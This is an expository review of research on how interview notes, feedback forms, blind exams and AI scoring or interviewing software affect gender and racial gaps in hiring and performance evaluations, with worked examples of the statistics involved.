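Burd, Bremner and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias and performance feedback*, randomly assigned 25,485 reviewers to one of two feedback forms. The reviewers wrote 45,693 reviews of 4,328 senior managers in a large British public organisation. Both forms asked about strengths, areas for development and overall leadership, but the new form's instructions put more emphasis on specific examples and practical advice. They also asked for examples of both how managers related to other people and how they pursued their team's objectives.

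Software then scored how concrete the comments were:

| Question | Request on the old form | Request on the new form | Effect of the new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Up to three examples | Examples about people and objectives | Less concrete |
| Development | Up to three examples | Concrete examples of how to improve | No clear change |
| Overall leadership | How the manager is a role model | Specific examples and any advice | More concrete |

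The new form made comments more concrete only where the old one had not already asked for examples. Employers may therefore gain little by rewording a request interviewers have already heard. The share of reviewers who opened the form but wrote no comments was also higher for the new form, at 19% compared with 15.4% for the old one. A strict fact-only form could have a similar problem, which would matter more because the person judging the candidate would have nothing else to read.

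The new form did not reduce gender differences in wording. The researchers trained a model to predict a manager's gender from the comments. Given one comment about a woman and one about a man, it correctly identified which was which about 60% of the time with either form, compared with 50% by chance.

Reviewers using the old form praised women more concretely than men and criticised them less concretely. This resembles the Bologna pattern, but here women received higher ratings than men. Reviewers also softened their criticism of women with phrases such as "I think that Anna needs to improve", even when the women's ratings were equal to men's. Vague criticism can come from an evaluator who is being gentle or from one who has condemned a woman's character, and in both cases it gives her less useful advice.

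The trial can't show whether writing examples changes a rating, because reviewers gave their ratings before they reached the comment questions. A future trial could reverse the order.

How much people write also varies. Nelson, Brewer and colleagues (2023), in *Taking the Time*, analysed 33,456 assessments that supervisors of doctors in training made during everyday work. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's summary, female supervisors gave fuller and more helpful feedback, but women in training were less likely to receive meaningful feedback, whatever the supervisor's gender. If interviewers behave similarly, a judge using a strict form would know less about female candidates even if every sentence about them were factual.

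### A vendor's collection of interview feedback

Researchers seldom get access to ordinary interview notes, but the software company Textio has analysed 10,377 assessments of more than 3,900 candidates. *Interview Feedback in 2025* (2025) reports that interviewers wrote 39% more when they rejected someone. Fischer and Breaugh, by contrast, found slightly more notes on applicants with higher ratings. Their interviewers were writing to help an adviser choose, whereas an interviewer who rejects someone may be writing in case of a complaint.

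Textio says in its press release that interviewers were 12 times as likely to mention a "great personality" when a candidate received an offer. They also called women "bubbly" 25 times as often as men. Fortune (2025) reports that successful men were more often described as "level-headed" and "confident".

These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing how common the words were. If "bubbly" appeared in 25 of 5,000 assessments of women and 1 of 5,000 assessments of men, the ratio would be 25, but 99.5% of the women's assessments would not contain the word. Men and women may also have applied for different jobs, and an interviewer has more reason to mention friendliness when assessing a receptionist than when assessing a programmer.

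Textio also has a commercial interest in the result. In March 2025, HR Brew (2025) described Textio's new AI tool for writing structured interview feedback, which employers are more likely to buy if they think their current feedback is poor. The employers in the collection may not be typical. The figures are a reason to examine interview notes more carefully, but they are weak evidence that personality words cause offers, because an interviewer may add "great personality" after deciding to hire someone.

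### Whether different words would change the decision

Letters of recommendation offer a partial test because the reader usually isn't the writer. IESE, a business school, describes research on phrases that raise doubt about an applicant, such as "she should do well with some guidance" (an invented example). These phrases lowered readers' opinions of men and women equally, but writers used them more often about women. The wording could therefore disadvantage women even when readers were fair, and a form that excluded such phrases might help.

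*Communal* descriptions, which present someone as warm or helpful, may have a similar effect. *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia* found that letter writers used them more for women, and that applicants described this way received less favourable hiring judgements. But *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2021) found no bias against women in 2,206 letters using standard word lists.

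Even where wording matters, it may explain only a small part of the gender gaps in careers. Baltrunaite, Casarico and Rizzica (2022), in *Women in economics*, attribute roughly 5 to 8% of gender gaps in economists' later outcomes to differences in how referees described men and women. If men were 10 percentage points more likely than women to get a certain kind of job, wording would account for less than one of those points.

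The interviewer who writes an evaluation often also helps make the hiring decision, so the wording may result from the decision rather than influence it. In an experiment reported in *Narratives in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Stubbs found that supervisors' incentives affected how favourable their written comments were. An employer could remove the adjectives without changing the incentive. Bias Interrupters (2024) reports that documented bias in a law firm's evaluations fell sharply after it intervened, but for the same reason, the change in the text doesn't establish that promotions became fairer.

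Researchers could test whether wording affects readers by preparing two versions of real interview reports, one with the original adjectives and one with only the underlying facts. They would need recordings of the interviews, since nobody can recover the facts from "arrogant" alone. They would then randomly vary the version and the candidate's apparent gender, and ask hiring managers whom they would invite back. If the gap between men and women were smaller with the factual version, the wording would have affected the managers' decisions.

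That experiment would not show whether writing facts changes the interviewer's own judgement. To test this, an employer would have to assign the two kinds of form at random, collect ratings after the notes were written, and follow the candidates through to the hiring decision. Independent assessors would also need to score recordings of the interviews so researchers could compare men and women who had given equally good answers.

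Few employers could run such a trial alone. Suppose a group of employers hires about 30% of the people it interviews, equally good women are 5 percentage points less likely than men to be hired, and fact-only notes halve that gap. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of candidates of each sex on each form would have to be about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.025² ≈ 10,500.

The total is about 42,000 interviewed candidates. The British feedback trial had a similar number of reviews, but it measured the wording of those reviews.

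## Field experiments and natural experiments in hiring

Employers adopt fact-only forms to make ratings and hiring fairer, but the wording of an evaluation is at best indirect evidence of either. Economists have studied ratings and hiring more directly. In field experiments, they randomly vary part of a real procedure. In natural experiments, they use a law or policy that changes the procedure for some jobs but not others. None of them tested a fact-only form, but several compared evaluators who had met the candidate with evaluators who had only a record, which is also the main difference between the common form and the strict one.

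### Sixty thousand practice interviews

In *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025) studied an American website where software engineers practise for job interviews by interviewing each other. One user solves a programming problem in a text editor that both can see, while talking to the other by video, and then they swap roles. After the session, each rates the other's code quality, problem solving, communication, likability and hireability.

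In about 60,000 of these interviews, women's ratings for code quality and problem solving were about 0.12 standard deviations lower than men's. The gap was much the same for male and female interviewers, and it hardly changed when the researchers accounted for education, experience and preparation. Men and women received equal ratings for communication. This pattern is somewhat surprising, because communication is judged largely on impression, while both people can read the code on the screen.

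Women's lower ratings could reflect worse code. From July 2017, the website offered automatic tests that checked whether a candidate's program gave the right answers. Women passed slightly fewer tests on average. Among users with test results, the gap in code ratings was 0.11 standard deviations. It fell to 0.08 when the researchers compared men and women with equal results, so correctness explained about a quarter of the gap.

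### Showing interviewers the test results

The website introduced the tests gradually, partly at random, so Amer and colleagues could examine whether better information reduced the gender gap in ratings. If interviewers marked women down because they wrongly believed that women write worse code, proof that a program worked should have helped women more than men. Either user could run the tests, and both saw the results before giving ratings. Users ran the tests about 71% of the time when they were available.

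Ratings rose for both sexes, but the gap did not narrow. Access to the tests raised men's code ratings by 0.16 standard deviations and women's by 0.09. The researchers conclude that false beliefs about women's ability cannot explain the gap. Their estimates are less decisive than that, because the website had far fewer women than men. The standard errors were 0.081 for women and 0.032 for men, so the change in the gap has a margin of error of roughly

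1.96 × √(0.081² + 0.032²) ≈ 0.17.

The best estimate is that the gap widened by 0.07, but the true effect could be anywhere from a widening of 0.24 to a narrowing of 0.10, which would have removed most of the original gap.

A later survey by the researchers better supports their conclusion. They asked computer science students to predict how fictional programmers would do on the tests. The students' predictions were similar for male and female programmers, and too low for both.

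### The same code without the conversation

For their main experiment, Amer and colleagues selected 456 programs that users had written on the website and paid computer science students to rate them on the same scale. The students saw no video and never spoke to the programmers. Each student rated four programs, two written by men and two by women. For one man and one woman, the student saw a first name and a cartoon figure that revealed the programmer's sex. For the other two, the student saw only an initial.

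| What the rater had | Women's average rating minus men's, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The code and a live conversation (all website users) | −0.12 |
| The code and the programmer's first name | +0.06 |
| The code and an initial | +0.03 |

The students' figures have a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so the students may have penalised women slightly, but probably not as much as the website users did. Those users had rated the same programs after a live conversation and gave the women lower ratings.

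The students might have been fairer because they differed from the website's users in other ways. For example, they earned bonuses for accurate predictions, and nobody was going to interview them in return. But the results were much the same when the researchers reweighted the students to match the users' sex and education. And website users whose careers most resembled the students' showed a larger gap than other users.

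Interviewers might also have known something relevant that the finished code did not show, such as how many hints a candidate needed. The researchers found that women took no longer than men to finish, and that adjusting for communication ratings narrowed the gap only slightly. They acknowledge that they could not measure every aspect of the conversation.

Live contact may matter for other kinds of discrimination too. Amer and colleagues cite the economist Soumitra Shukla, who found that caste discrimination in India arose only when a personal interview revealed the candidate's caste.

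### What might go wrong in a conversation

If contact with the candidate produces the gender gap, longer contact might widen it. Sessions on the practice website run longer when the interviewer is slow to solve his own problem, which is unrelated to the quality of a woman's code. Each extra 15 minutes from this source was associated with a gap 0.026 standard deviations wider.

This result is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the researchers account for differences between interviewers, although its size barely changes. Contact also lasts longer when a woman takes longer to code, yet the gap was no wider in those cases. The experiment with the students is much stronger evidence that contact matters.

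The gap was about twice as large among interviewers who had studied in parts of the United States where people more readily associate science with men. That difference is also significant only at the 10% level. The comparison is based on where interviewers studied, so it doesn't measure their own attitudes.

The website kept no recordings, so Amer and colleagues analysed 189 public videos from a similar service, using a Google language model to rate how the interviewer and the candidate behaved. Interviewers seemed harsher, more impatient and more condescending with women, and interrupted them more often. Women apologised more. Harshness and apologies were both associated with lower ratings. But only about 13 of the candidates (7%) were women. An interviewer may also become impatient because a candidate is doing badly, in which case the impatience didn't cause the low rating.

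### From computer code to interview notes

Interviewers on the website could read everything the candidate had written, which gave them a better record than any interviewer's notes could. They still rated women's code lower, and test results did not clearly reduce the gap. This counts against the common fact-only form, because if interviewers can underrate a complete program after talking to the woman who wrote it, they can probably do the same with their own notes on how she handled a disagreement.

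The results are more encouraging for the strict form. The students, like the judge on a strict form, had never met the candidates, and they rated men and women about equally even when they knew each candidate's gender. But the students read the candidates' own work, whereas the judge reads notes that the conversation may have slanted. A transcript would put the judge closer to the students' position.

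Code is also unusually easy to separate from the person who wrote it. The support-team candidate's answer about the launch includes how she tells it, and some of that may matter for leading a team. Even a full transcript would leave out her tone of voice.

It's uncertain how well results from practice interviews apply to hiring. The users rated fellow job seekers, and no job depended on the score. They chose a number from 1 to 4 and didn't have to write down evidence first. Trained interviewers who have to justify their scores might be less swayed by a bad impression, though they also have more at stake.

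The researchers estimate that closing the gap in code ratings would raise women's employment as software engineers at six large technology companies by 2.3%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that the link between practice ratings and later jobs would hold if the ratings changed. They advise employers to assess code separately from the live interview but to keep the interview, since dropping it could hurt women with strong social skills.

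### Blind exams and interviews in Brazil

The Brazilian evidence concerns actual hiring decisions. Brazil fills most government jobs through public competitions in which the candidates' final scores determine who gets an offer. In October 1988, a new constitution required these competitions to be impartial but did not specify how. Federal officials changed the competitions in different ways for different occupations. State governments took several years to follow.

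Mocanu (2024), in *Designing Gender Equity*, used this delay as a natural experiment. For each occupation, Mocanu compared how the gap between men and women changed in federal jobs with how it changed in state jobs. The data came from official gazettes, which published candidates' names, their scores at each stage and the final decisions.

The reform closed the gender gap in final scores and cut the gap in hiring rates by 0.7 percentage points, or 44%. Women gained on the written exams, which examiners now marked without knowing who had written them. The gap in interview scores did not change, so interviewers apparently did not compensate by favouring men more. The gains did not come from better women applying, because women's scores rose even more when Mocanu compared repeat applicants with themselves.

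The effect depended on what officials changed. In the table, "interview" also includes oral and practical exams, and a "blind" exam is one whose marker doesn't know the candidate's identity.

| Before the reform | After the reform | Gap in hiring rates |
|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Blind written exam | About 33% smaller |
| Interview | Interview and blind written exam | About 35% smaller |
| Interview | Blind written exam | About 41% smaller |
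| Written exam and interview | Blind written exam and interview | No change on average |
| Written exam and interview | Blind written exam | No change on average |

The percentages describe gaps of very different sizes. Making an existing exam blind narrowed the gap by only about half a percentage point, because the gap was small to begin with. Where officials had relied on interviews alone, the gap was about 17 points, and adding a blind exam narrowed it by about 6.

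Adding an exam can help women without making interviewers fairer. Suppose interviewers take a point off every woman's score, and the exam treats everyone equally. If the interview counts for only 20% of the final score, women lose 0.2 points instead of 1. In Brazil, the interview's weight fell from 100% to as little as 20% in some competitions. Similarly, in occupations that kept their interviews and made an existing exam blind, the gap narrowed only where the exam counted for at least half of the final score.

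A fact-only form that shows the candidate's name is not blind in this sense. Even an anonymised form differs from the Brazilian exams, because an interviewer chose what to record.

### How removing information can preserve a gap

It may seem odd that dropping the interview did not help women on average, since an interview gives evaluators so much freedom to be biased. Mocanu explains this as a trade-off between bias and information. An interview may be biased and still reveal something useful about the candidate. When evaluators have less evidence about a person, they rely more on what they believe about the person's group. In simplified form, an evaluator's estimate of a candidate's ability is

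estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × believed group average,

where w is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evidence is more reliable.

The same problem could arise with a fact-only form. Suppose a hiring manager believes that men average 6 out of 10 and women 5. He reads write-ups of a man and a woman whose answers each deserve an 8. With a full write-up that includes the interviewer's opinions, w is 0.8, but the interviewer's prejudice lowers the manager's estimate for the woman by 0.4. A short factual write-up contains no prejudice but much less evidence, so w is 0.4.

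| Write-up | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with opinions | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 = 7.0 | 0.6 |
| Short, facts only | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2 | 0.6 |

The form has removed the interviewer's prejudice, but the gap is as large as before because the manager now relies more on his own. A factual write-up detailed enough to bring w back to 0.8 would reduce the gap to 0.2. If the company also removed every sign of the candidates' sex, the manager would have to use the same average for both, and the gap would disappear.

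Mocanu's explanation is weaker for that last step. Where officials dropped the interview, only the blind exam remained, and an examiner who doesn't know that a candidate is a woman can't let a low opinion of women affect her score. Perhaps the interviews and practical exams in these occupations had shown strengths in women that the written exam didn't reveal. Occupations that already used both methods also had a much smaller gap than those that relied on interviews alone, so there was less of a gap to remove.

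The exception to this average was jobs that required at most a high school diploma, where dropping the interview seemed to help women, although the result was only marginally significant. Mocanu suggests that interviews reveal less about candidates for these jobs, so employers lose little information by dropping the interview.

Amer and colleagues cite two studies of technology hiring, by Feld and colleagues (2022) and by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023), in which more information about candidates narrowed the gender gap. This fits the equation, because stronger evidence makes a mistaken belief about women matter less. In both studies, the recruiters had no live contact with the candidates. Test results did not help women on the practice website, perhaps because the problem there came from the conversation and not from mistaken beliefs that the tests could correct.

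The contrast suggests that factual detail will help a manager who has only read about the candidates more than it will help the interviewer who has just met them.

### Software that scores recorded answers

An employer can also have software do the scoring. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. They asked most applicants to record themselves, with no interviewer present, answering five standard questions, such as how they had pursued a difficult goal.

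Four professional recruiters and a commercial scoring program then rated the same 1,019 interviews using the same rubric. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the program processed only transcripts, with no résumés or direct information about the applicants' sex or race.

| | Recruiters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score minus men's, in standard deviations | −0.11 | +0.25 |
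| Minority applicants' average minus others', in standard deviations | −0.14 | +0.19 |
| Men's share of the top quarter | 63% | 48% |
| Minority applicants' share of the top quarter | about 30% | about 37% |

"Minority applicants" here are mostly Black and Hispanic, and "others" are mostly White and Asian. Of the people rated, 59% were men and 32% were minority applicants.

The recruiters' scores clearly differed from the software's in how men and women compared, but the scores do not show which were right. If the women's answers really were 0.25 standard deviations better, the software's scores were fair and the recruiters underrated women by 0.36. If men and women answered equally well, the recruiters underrated women by 0.11 and the software's scores for women were 0.25 too high. The gap between men and women in the recruiters' scores is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

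Avery and colleagues checked whether software or recruiter scores better predicted which applicants had a new job or role about a year later. Applicants with a software score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 4 points for a recruiter's score. This favours the software, but even its scores explained only about 2% of the variation. Whether applicants found a new job also depended on other employers' decisions, which may be biased too.

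The researchers found that the scores predicted success about equally well for men and women. As with interviewers' ratings, that doesn't rule out a fixed bonus or penalty for one group.

The software's scores showed less sign of a halo effect. The recruiters' scores for each of the last four questions correlated above .80 with their scores for the first, while the software's correlations were between .49 and .56. Both scored the same answers, so the recruiters probably let the first answer influence how they scored the rest.

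No group of recruiters judged the applicants from transcripts alone, which would have been the most useful comparison for fact-only forms. The software differed from the recruiters both in how it scored answers and in what record it used. A transcript-only group would have shown how much of the disagreement came from hearing and seeing the applicants. Its recruiters would also have been in nearly the same position as a separate judge working from a strict form, but with a complete record.

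The recruiters rated women slightly lower without ever speaking to the applicants. If that gap is real, live conversation can't be the only source of bias. A face or a voice may influence a rating even when a first name next to a piece of code does not.

### Software that asks the questions

If interviewers treat men and women differently during the conversation, changing who scores the answers will not undo the effect on what applicants said. Some employers now use software to conduct the interview as well. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment that compared applicants interviewed by an AI agent with applicants interviewed by a person. According to Avery and colleagues, people later evaluated both sets of applicants. This design can help separate the interviewer's influence on the answers from the evaluator's influence on the score, if researchers compare results across groups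 such as men and women.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to two selection procedures. In one, recruiters chose finalists from résumés and an automatic résumé score. In the other, software interviewed the applicants and rated their skills, and recruiters chose finalists using its report, the transcript and the video. Each procedure produced 35 finalists. A human interviewer then decided whether each finalist passed, without knowing which procedure had selected them.

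Of the finalists the software had interviewed, 54% passed, compared with 34% of the others. Because there were so few finalists, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 23 points. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which makes the software and advertised the job.

A higher pass rate would not show that the procedure was fairer, because the final interviewer could also have been biased. The sample of 70 finalists was also too small to show much about sex discrimination. Women were only about 23% of the applicants, and if they made up the same share of the finalists, each procedure produced about eight female finalists.

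The software changed which applicants ranked highest. Aka and colleagues ranked the same applicants by interview score and by résumé score. The third of applicants who gained most from the interview score had an average of 2.7 years of experience and an average age of 24. The third who lost most averaged 5.6 years of experience and were 27 on average. For a junior job, this may correct résumé scores that give too much credit for years worked, but it could also disadvantage older applicants who would do the job equally well, and the rankings alone can't show which is happening.

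Software might also treat candidates more evenly during the interview. Aka and colleagues compared transcripts of 575 interviews conducted by the software with transcripts of 575 conducted by people for similar jobs. Raters, who included another language model, gave the software higher scores for conversational flow, and its scores varied less between interviews. This consistency would be an advantage if human interviewers are harsher with women, as the videos analysed by Amer and colleagues suggest, but it does not prove that the software treats men and women equally.

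Software can also be biased. Avery and colleagues' scoring program was trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, so it may have picked up any prejudice those experts shared. In research that Aka and colleagues cite, language models scored women's résumés higher, and Black men's lower, than those of other candidates with comparable qualifications. To test interview software for such bias, researchers would need to give it identical answers and change only the clues to the speaker's sex or race.

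### Who drops out before the interview

Applicants can also react to a new procedure by withdrawing. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, 85% of applicants stayed in the process when they only had to confirm their interest, but 40% completed a recorded interview. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the interview, but equally likely to confirm their interest. Aka and colleagues also found that women were slightly more likely than men to drop out before the software's interview.

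To find out why people withdraw, Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with suitable skills a job advertisement, followed by an invitation to either a recorded interview or a live online one. On average, participants rated the recorded interview 6.6 out of 10 for fairness and the live one 7.8. They also assumed that the employer had invited more competitors to the recorded interview. A procedure that scores women more favourably can therefore still lose some of them if applicants think it is unfair.

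In Brazil, by contrast, making an existing written exam blind increased women's share of applicants. Adding an exam to an interview did not, possibly because the extra stage meant more work for applicants.

Withdrawals may offset part of the gain from a new scoring method. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, the recorded interview raised men's share of the remaining applicants by about 5 percentage points, which was just short of statistically significant. Ranking those applicants by the software's scores instead of the recruiters' lowered men's share of the top quarter by about 15 points. An employer that adopted both changes could still shortlist more women, but one that introduced recorded interviews and left the scoring to recruiters would risk losing women without that gain.

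## Surveys, court records and case reports on the forms in use

Researchers running a field experiment can check that interviewers follow the new procedure, but employers often don't check how their managers use a fact-only form. A busy manager can leave half of it blank or write down the facts after choosing whom to hire. The evidence on everyday use comes from surveys, organisations that changed their forms, and lawsuits.

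### Whether interviewers keep to the procedure

Researchers have paid less attention to notes than to scales. Levashina and colleagues coded 104 published interviews, of which 19% included detailed notes and 66% had anchored scales. Only 31 of the 104 were real job interviews, and of those, about five included detailed notes and 21 had anchored scales. Five interviews are too few to show how employers in general take notes, let alone whether their interviewers leave out adjectives.

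Surveys mostly ask about structured interviews as a whole. Terpstra and Rozell reported in 1997 that the main reason for not using them was a belief that they weren't useful. An employer could answer that objection with evidence on validity, but others are harder to answer. Lievens and De Paepe found in 2004 that interviewers who valued discretion were less inclined to use structure, and Dipboye and colleagues suggested that interviewers abandon structured interviews when they feel a loss of control or get bored. A fact-only form takes away less discretion than a script because the interviewer can still choose the questions, but writing down every answer could be just as tedious.

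In four studies, interviewers with training or experience in structured interviews viewed them favourably. Practice may make interviewers like structure more, or people who already like it may be more willing to sign up for the training. A fifth study found that experienced interviewers were more negative about structured interviews.

Interviewers who mainly want to attract candidates also favour structure less than those who mainly want to choose between them. This could make compliance uneven within a company. A manager might skip the form when recruiting a programmer he already wants but use it for everyone else, so the company would have a record of the other candidates' weak answers but not the programmer's.

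Recording interviews might improve compliance, because interviewers would know that someone could compare the recording with the form. Levashina and colleagues propose this but cite no direct test. They list as open questions how much recording is needed and whether interviewers would accept it. About ten of the 31 real interviews in their survey included recording. Employers with recordings could already check what their interviewers leave out of the notes.

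### What applicants think

Applicants have mixed reactions to structured interviews. In *Developing a Nomological Network for Interview Structure*, Chapman and Zweig (2005) surveyed 812 interviewees and 592 interviewers from more than 500 organisations about their interviews. According to Levashina and colleagues, the interviewees found structured interviews more difficult and less fair, and were less inclined to accept a job offer after one. But the interviewees were students looking for short-term jobs, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone turned an offer down. Employers also chose their own interview style, so the students may have been reacting to something else about those employers.

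Other studies are more favourable to structured interviews. Conway and Peneno found no difference in perceived fairness between structured and unstructured questions in real interviews. Kohn and Dipboye found that information about the job and the organisation reduced applicants' dislike of structure. Day and Carroll found that applicants who received the questions in advance considered the interview fairer.

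Little of this is about the form itself. As Levashina and colleagues point out, candidates may resent a rule against asking questions but not know that a rating scale exists. They wouldn't see a ban on adjectives either. They would notice an interviewer who looked at the page for most of the conversation, which is a possible drawback of near-verbatim notes.

### Three pieces of evidence for every rating

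Joan Williams and colleagues at the Center for WorkLife Law changed a midsize American law firm's form for performance reviews, not interviews, and compared the results with the previous year's. Harvard Business Review's *How One Company Worked to Root Out Bias from Performance Reviews* (2021) explains that the old form had an open question that named no competencies. The new form listed competencies and asked for at least three pieces of evidence for each rating. This is the milder version of the fact-only rule, which allows opinions supported by evidence.

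| What the reviews contained | Group | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mention of leadership | People of colour | 9.5% | 100% |
| An occasion when the person took initiative | People of colour | 19% | 94% |
| A negative comment on personality | People of colour | 14% | 0% |
| Constructive feedback (share of comments) | People of colour | 17% | 49% |
| Constructive feedback (share of comments) | White women | 10.5% | 29.5% |
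| Constructive feedback (share of comments) | White men | 15% | 27% |
| A mistake | People of colour | 43% | 78% |
| A mistake | White people | 26% of men, 31% of women | 43% |

The largest changes are the least surprising, because the new form listed taking initiative as a competency and evaluators usually comment on something when they have to. The same probably applies to leadership. The increase does show that evaluators could think of examples when they had to give them, which suggests that the old reviews had left out relevant facts about people of colour.

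The figures on mistakes are less encouraging. The gap between people of colour and their white colleagues was 12 to 17 percentage points on the old form and 35 on the new one. If the two years' figures count the same thing, the problem grew, though Harvard Business Review treats it as an old problem that persisted. Evaluators who need evidence may write down mistakes they would once have kept to themselves, and if they notice or remember more mistakes by people of colour, they will record more of those. The new form also asked for each person's two or three top competencies. Evaluators listed effectiveness, a key value at the firm, for 33% of people of colour, 63% of white men and 80% of white women.

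The firm introduced a one-hour workshop along with the form. Evaluators saw real comments from the previous year and had to identify the pattern of bias, if any, in each, so they may have learned which remarks to avoid. Training materials can apparently change ratings without a new form. Equality Action Center's *Tools for Performance Evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment, run with Monica Biernat, in which half the participants, chosen at random, read a guide to bias and heard a short summary of it before reviewing hypothetical employees. Those participants gave women and Black workers higher ratings and bonuses, and recommended them more for promotion.

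The firm had no comparison group, and the article doesn't give the number of employees. The percentages for people of colour on the old form fit a group of 21, in which 2, 3, 4 and 9 people would make 9.5%, 14%, 19% and 43%. Those on the new form fit a group of 18. Multiples of these numbers would also fit, but if the groups were that small, the number of people who received negative personality comments fell from three to none. If three of the 39 reviews contained such a comment and the form made no difference, all three would be on the old form by chance about one time in seven.

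Harvard Business Review also reports that white men lost their advantage over people of colour in promotion recommendations, but it gives no figures for this. Recommendations are closer to a real decision than the wording is. The team that designed the changes also assessed them, and it had no independent measure of how well the lawyers worked.

Equality Action Center's *Tools for Hiring & Recruiting* (2025) applies the idea to interviews, advising employers to rate answers on a consistent scale and support the ratings with evidence. It cites no trial of that rule in hiring. Three pieces of evidence for each of five competencies makes 15, which seems manageable, since the interviewers in Fischer and Breaugh's study already wrote about 14 notes on each applicant. But a performance reviewer can draw on a year of work, while an interviewer who has heard one story about a disagreement may have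 to stretch it to fill three lines.

Employers can also enforce a form by sending completed reviews back. One organisation described by Equality Action Center returned reviews to supervisors whose ratings of an underrepresented group were far from the average. The supervisors had to reconsider the reviews or treat the low ratings as a performance problem that needed a formal plan. Over time, the ratings of these groups converged with those of majority men. The supervisors may have become fairer, or they may have learned to avoid scores that would be returned.

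### The Israeli army's closing judgement

A strict fact-only form requires evidence and also takes the overall judgement away from the interviewer. An interview that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed for the Israeli army is a useful test of whether anything is lost without that judgement.

Kahneman told the writer Annie Duke that in 1955, when he was a lieutenant with a bachelor's degree, the army asked him to set up an interview for combat soldiers (transcript in Duke, *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*). Until then, interviewers had chatted with each recruit, formed an impression and given a final score. Kahneman had just read Paul Meehl's book on clinical and statistical prediction, which had made him wary of intuition. He chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score each trait before asking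 about the next.

The interviewers hated the new interview, and one told Kahneman, "You are turning us into robots". As a compromise, Kahneman let them close their eyes after the sixth score and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be. Army data some months later showed that the new interview had predicted the soldiers' performance much better than the old one. To Kahneman's surprise, the closing judgement predicted performance as well as the average of the six scores did, and it added information to those scores.

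The second part of that result matters most here. If two ratings each have validity r and correlate with each other at c, their average has a validity of

r × √(2 / (1 + c)).

With invented values of .30 for r and .6 for c, the average reaches about .34. If the closing judgement had merely repeated the six scores, c would be 1 and averaging would add nothing. The interviewers had evidently noticed something relevant that the six traits missed. A form that forbids any overall judgement would lose that information.

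The result also supports making interviewers wait before they reach a conclusion. Kahneman argues that people form an intuition quickly and spend the rest of an unstructured interview justifying it, whereas giving six separate scores makes them take in more information first. He adds that the scores have to come before the conclusion, because people often invent reasons for a conclusion they have already reached.

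This is one man's recollection, given nearly 70 years later and without figures. The army also seems to have replaced one interview with the other, so the recruits or the measures of performance may have changed too. The account is about how well the interviews predicted performance, not whether they were biased. A closing judgement can contain both useful information and prejudice, and if the army's measures included the opinions of officers who shared that prejudice, it would not have shown up in the results.

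A biased closing judgement does less harm if it counts for less, as with the interviews in Brazil's public competitions. If it is one of seven equal ratings, taking a point off every woman's closing judgement lowers women's final scores by only about 0.14 points. There is no such limit on the harm if the manager may overrule the scores.

Kahneman's advice to employers rules out that last option. In a passage quoted in Ross Clennett's *Recruiters have much to thank Daniel Kahneman for although its mostly ignored* (2024), Kahneman tells employers to add up six scores and hire the person with the highest total, even if they like someone else better. This is stricter than the army's procedure because it leaves out the closing judgement. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review), which Kahneman co-wrote, again includes a final evaluation, made after the separate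 ratings and based on them.

Later research in the same army raises some doubt about how much the interviewer contributes. Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982), in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, tried to replace the army's individual interview with a questionnaire that recruits completed in groups. The questionnaire predicted recruits' performance in elementary training, as assessed by commanding officers and fellow soldiers, about as well as the interview did, and the researchers preferred it because it was cheaper. If the interview score still included the closing judgement, that judgement gave the interview no predictive advantage over the questionnaire. But basic training is a narrow test, and an interviewer's impression might add more to predictions of later service.

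### What judges say about interviews

Many employers want factual notes in case a rejected candidate sues. *Employment Interview on Trial* (Williamson, Campion and colleagues, 1997) examined judges' written opinions in 99 American federal cases from 1972 to 1995 in which someone alleged discrimination in an interview. The cases included 84 claims of *disparate treatment*, meaning that the employer treated someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and 46 claims of *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice shut out more members of one group and the employer couldn't show that it was related to the job. Employers won 51% of the disparate treatment claims and 54% of the disparate impact claims.

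The researchers scored each interview from 1 to 5 on 17 features of structure, as far as the opinion described them. Four of these bear on interview forms:

| Average score | Treatment claims: employer lost | Treatment claims: employer won | Impact claims: employer lost | Impact claims: employer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria based on behaviour, not traits | 2.53 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.05 |
| Standard questions | 1.35 | 3.22 | 1.38 | 3.27 |
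| Little discretion for the interviewer | 1.35 | 3.22 | 1.21 | 2.73 |
| Use of a rating form | 2.10 | 2.57 | 2.83 | 2.80 |

Employers won more often when they judged candidates on behaviour, and when they asked everyone the same questions. Having a rating form made no significant difference, although only 24 opinions on treatment claims and 16 on impact claims gave enough detail to score it. The study offers some support for behavioural criteria, but it can't show whether factual notes help an employer win because note-taking was not among the 17 features.

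When Williamson and colleagues combined the features into three groups, only the group for objective, job-related criteria had its own clear link with the verdict. In treatment claims, one more point on that group was associated with odds of the employer winning about 2.5 times as high, after adjustment for the type of case and the judge. That would raise an even chance to about 71%, but the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The judge mattered more. The employer's odds were about 5.4 times as high when a Republican president had appointed the judge, which would raise an even chance to 84%.

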